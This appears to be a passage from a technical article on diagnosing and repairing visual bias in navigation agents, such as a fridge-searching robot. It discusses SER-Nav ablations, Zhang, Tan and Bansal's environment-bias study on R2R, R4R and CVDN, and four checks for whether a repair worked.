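In a search for a fridge, a doorway near an oven might have S = 0.4 and A = 0.3, while a corridor with a white wardrobe might have S = 0.6 and I = 0.5. If C is 0.2 for both, the doorway scores 0.7/1.2 = 0.58 and the corridor scores 0.6/1.7 = 0.35. Without A and I, the corridor would have scored higher, at 0.50 to the doorway's 0.33.

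If the robot reaches the doorway and finds no fridge, it adds inhibition there too. An inhibition of 0.9 would reduce the doorway's score to 0.33, and the robot would try the corridor. The inhibition fades with time, so the robot can come back in case the detector missed the fridge.

SER-Nav succeeded in 74.5% of 1,000 searches. Leaving out parts of the system gave the following results.

| Version of SER-Nav | Success |
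|---|---|
| Complete | 74.5% |
| No inhibition after failed searches | 71.3% |
| No inhibition from lookalikes | 69.8% |
| No support from related objects | 65.4% |
| Random lists of related and similar objects | 61.2% |

The 3.2-point effect of remembering failed searches is small enough that it could be due to chance, but the larger differences are more convincing. The last row is a kind of control that language-based augmentation lacks. Random lists did worse than leaving out the support, so a wrong assumption can apparently be worse than no assumption. A language model independently generated three sets of lists, which averaged 73.6%. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on one lucky list.

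An and colleagues' method makes the robot easier to explain, because a person can see how much the oven and the wardrobe contributed to each score, but they don't use an explanation to find a fault. The method corrects the choices of a planner with readable scores, and a GRU agent has no such scores.

### From diagnosis to repair in route following

In *Diagnosing the Environment Bias in Vision-and-Language Navigation*, Zhang, Tan and Bansal (2020) diagnosed and then reduced bias in agents that follow written directions. Most of these agents did much better in houses they had trained in than in new ones. On the R2R benchmark, nearly all the earlier agents they list had a gap of 9.7 to 30.9 percentage points. Their own agent succeeded on 56.1% of new routes through familiar houses and 47.5% of routes through new houses.

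One possible reason the agent did worse in new houses was that the instructions for them were worded differently. Zhang and colleagues measured how closely each test instruction resembled the training instructions and found similar distributions for familiar and new houses. When they compared instructions with the same degree of resemblance, the agent still did better in familiar houses, so the wording couldn't explain the gap.

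The agent might instead have memorised how the viewpoints in each house connect. To test this, the researchers trained an agent with all visual features set to zero, so that it had only the instruction and the connections. It succeeded on 38.5% of routes in familiar houses and 41.0% in new ones, so the advantage of familiar houses disappeared without images.

In the same figures, the images added 17.6 points in familiar houses (56.1 − 38.5) but only 6.5 in new ones (47.5 − 41.0).

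They then trained agents on only part of each house. When they divided the houses by floor, the agents succeeded on 62.5% of routes that crossed training routes, 47.8% of routes on the other floors of the same houses, and 42.4% of routes in new houses. Much of the drop therefore occurred within the same building. Routes on other floors may also be harder, but the order was the same when they divided the houses into side-by-side areas (58.9%, 52.6% and 46.7%).

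This left the appearance of the rooms as the most likely cause. The agent's visual features came from ResNet, a network pretrained on photographs, and included colours and textures as well as information about objects. The researchers replaced these features with 1,000 probabilities, one for each category of object or scene that ResNet can recognise. Although these probabilities describe a room only crudely, the gap shrank, which supports this explanation.

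To reduce the bias, they tried better descriptions of what is in view, such as how much of the image each kind of object covers. The table shows the results for features that a network learned to estimate from the images. R4R and CVDN are two other benchmarks set in the same scanned homes. CVDN measures progress towards the goal instead of success.

| Benchmark | Visual features | Familiar houses | New houses | Gap |
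|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2R | ordinary | 56.1% | 47.5% | 8.6 |
| R2R | semantic | 52.6% | 53.3% | −0.7 |
| R4R | ordinary | 54.6% | 30.7% | 23.9 |
| R4R | semantic | 38.0% | 34.3% | 3.7 |
| CVDN | ordinary | 6.60 | 3.05 | 3.55 |
| CVDN | semantic | 5.82 | 4.41 | 1.41 |

The gap between familiar and new houses almost closed on R2R, and the agent improved by 5.8 points in new houses. On R4R, the gap shrank by 20.2 points, but 16.6 of those points came from doing worse in familiar houses and only 3.6 from doing better in new ones. A small gap therefore doesn't show that a repair worked. Zhang and colleagues mention an earlier agent that had no gap but succeeded on just 31% of routes in both kinds of house.

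The loss in familiar houses doesn't matter much if the robot will work in homes it has never seen, since part of what it lost may have been memories of particular rooms. If it will spend years in one home, the developer might prefer to keep those memories.

The researchers diagnosed the problem by comparing success rates and changing the agent's inputs and training routes, without using a saliency map. They traced it to a kind of information (low-level appearance) but not to a particular feature, and that was enough to fix it. A robot looking for a fridge that receives only "wall 40%, floor 30%, doorway 15%" can't follow green paint, even if nobody noticed that it used to. It also can't use floor tiles as a clue to the kitchen unless the description has a separate category for them.

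### How to tell whether a repair worked

Suppose the fridge robot used to fail in 5 of 100 searches with green kitchen walls and in 55 of 100 with white ones. After a repair, the developer should check four things:

1. The original bias test now gives a better result, for example 8 failures with white walls instead of 55.
2. The robot succeeds at least as often as before in ordinary new homes.
3. It still uses sensible priors. If it used to try the kitchen first in 80 of 100 houses with ordinary wall colours, it should still do so in about 80.
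4. It has not replaced the old shortcut with another one.

None of the studies covers all four.

| Study | Bias test repeated | Ordinary performance | Useful priors | Substitute shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoftijzer and colleagues | yes, loss fell from 31 to 9 points | fell from 45% to 39% | not tested | not tested |
| Bertoin and colleagues | yes, with new backgrounds | rose | no rooms to search | not tested |
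| Sun and colleagues | no | rose | no rooms to search | not tested |
| Dang and colleagues | only by measuring attention | rose from 69.1% to 74.3% | attention still varied sensibly between rooms | not tested |
| An and colleagues | no | 74.5%, against 63.6% for VLFM | built in, and they raised success | not tested |
| Zhang and colleagues | yes, gap fell from 8.6 to −0.7 points | rose from 47.5% to 53.3% in new houses | not tested | not tested |

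Zhang and colleagues provide the strongest evidence in navigation, because they repeated their test on several benchmarks and the agent improved in new houses on all of them. Hoftijzer and colleagues used a more specific test for bias, but their fix made the agent perform worse in ordinary conditions.

The empty last column is a weakness, because a network that can no longer use one easy cue may well learn the next easiest. The wall-colour experiment could even have encouraged this. Hoftijzer and colleagues gave all kitchens the same walls, floor and ceiling, but their tests changed only the walls. If the kitchen floor looked different from the bedroom floor, it predicted the room as reliably as the wall colour did. The augmented agent could have learned to identify rooms by their floors, and repainting the walls would not have revealed this.

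The developer can't test every feature of a house for this, but she can use attribution to choose which ones to test. Suppose she computes saliency maps for the same 50 doorway views before and after the repair, and the walls' share of total saliency falls from 40% to 15% while the floor's rises from 20% to 45%. She should then test the floor's influence by swapping the kitchen and bedroom floors in 100 houses and seeing where the robot goes.
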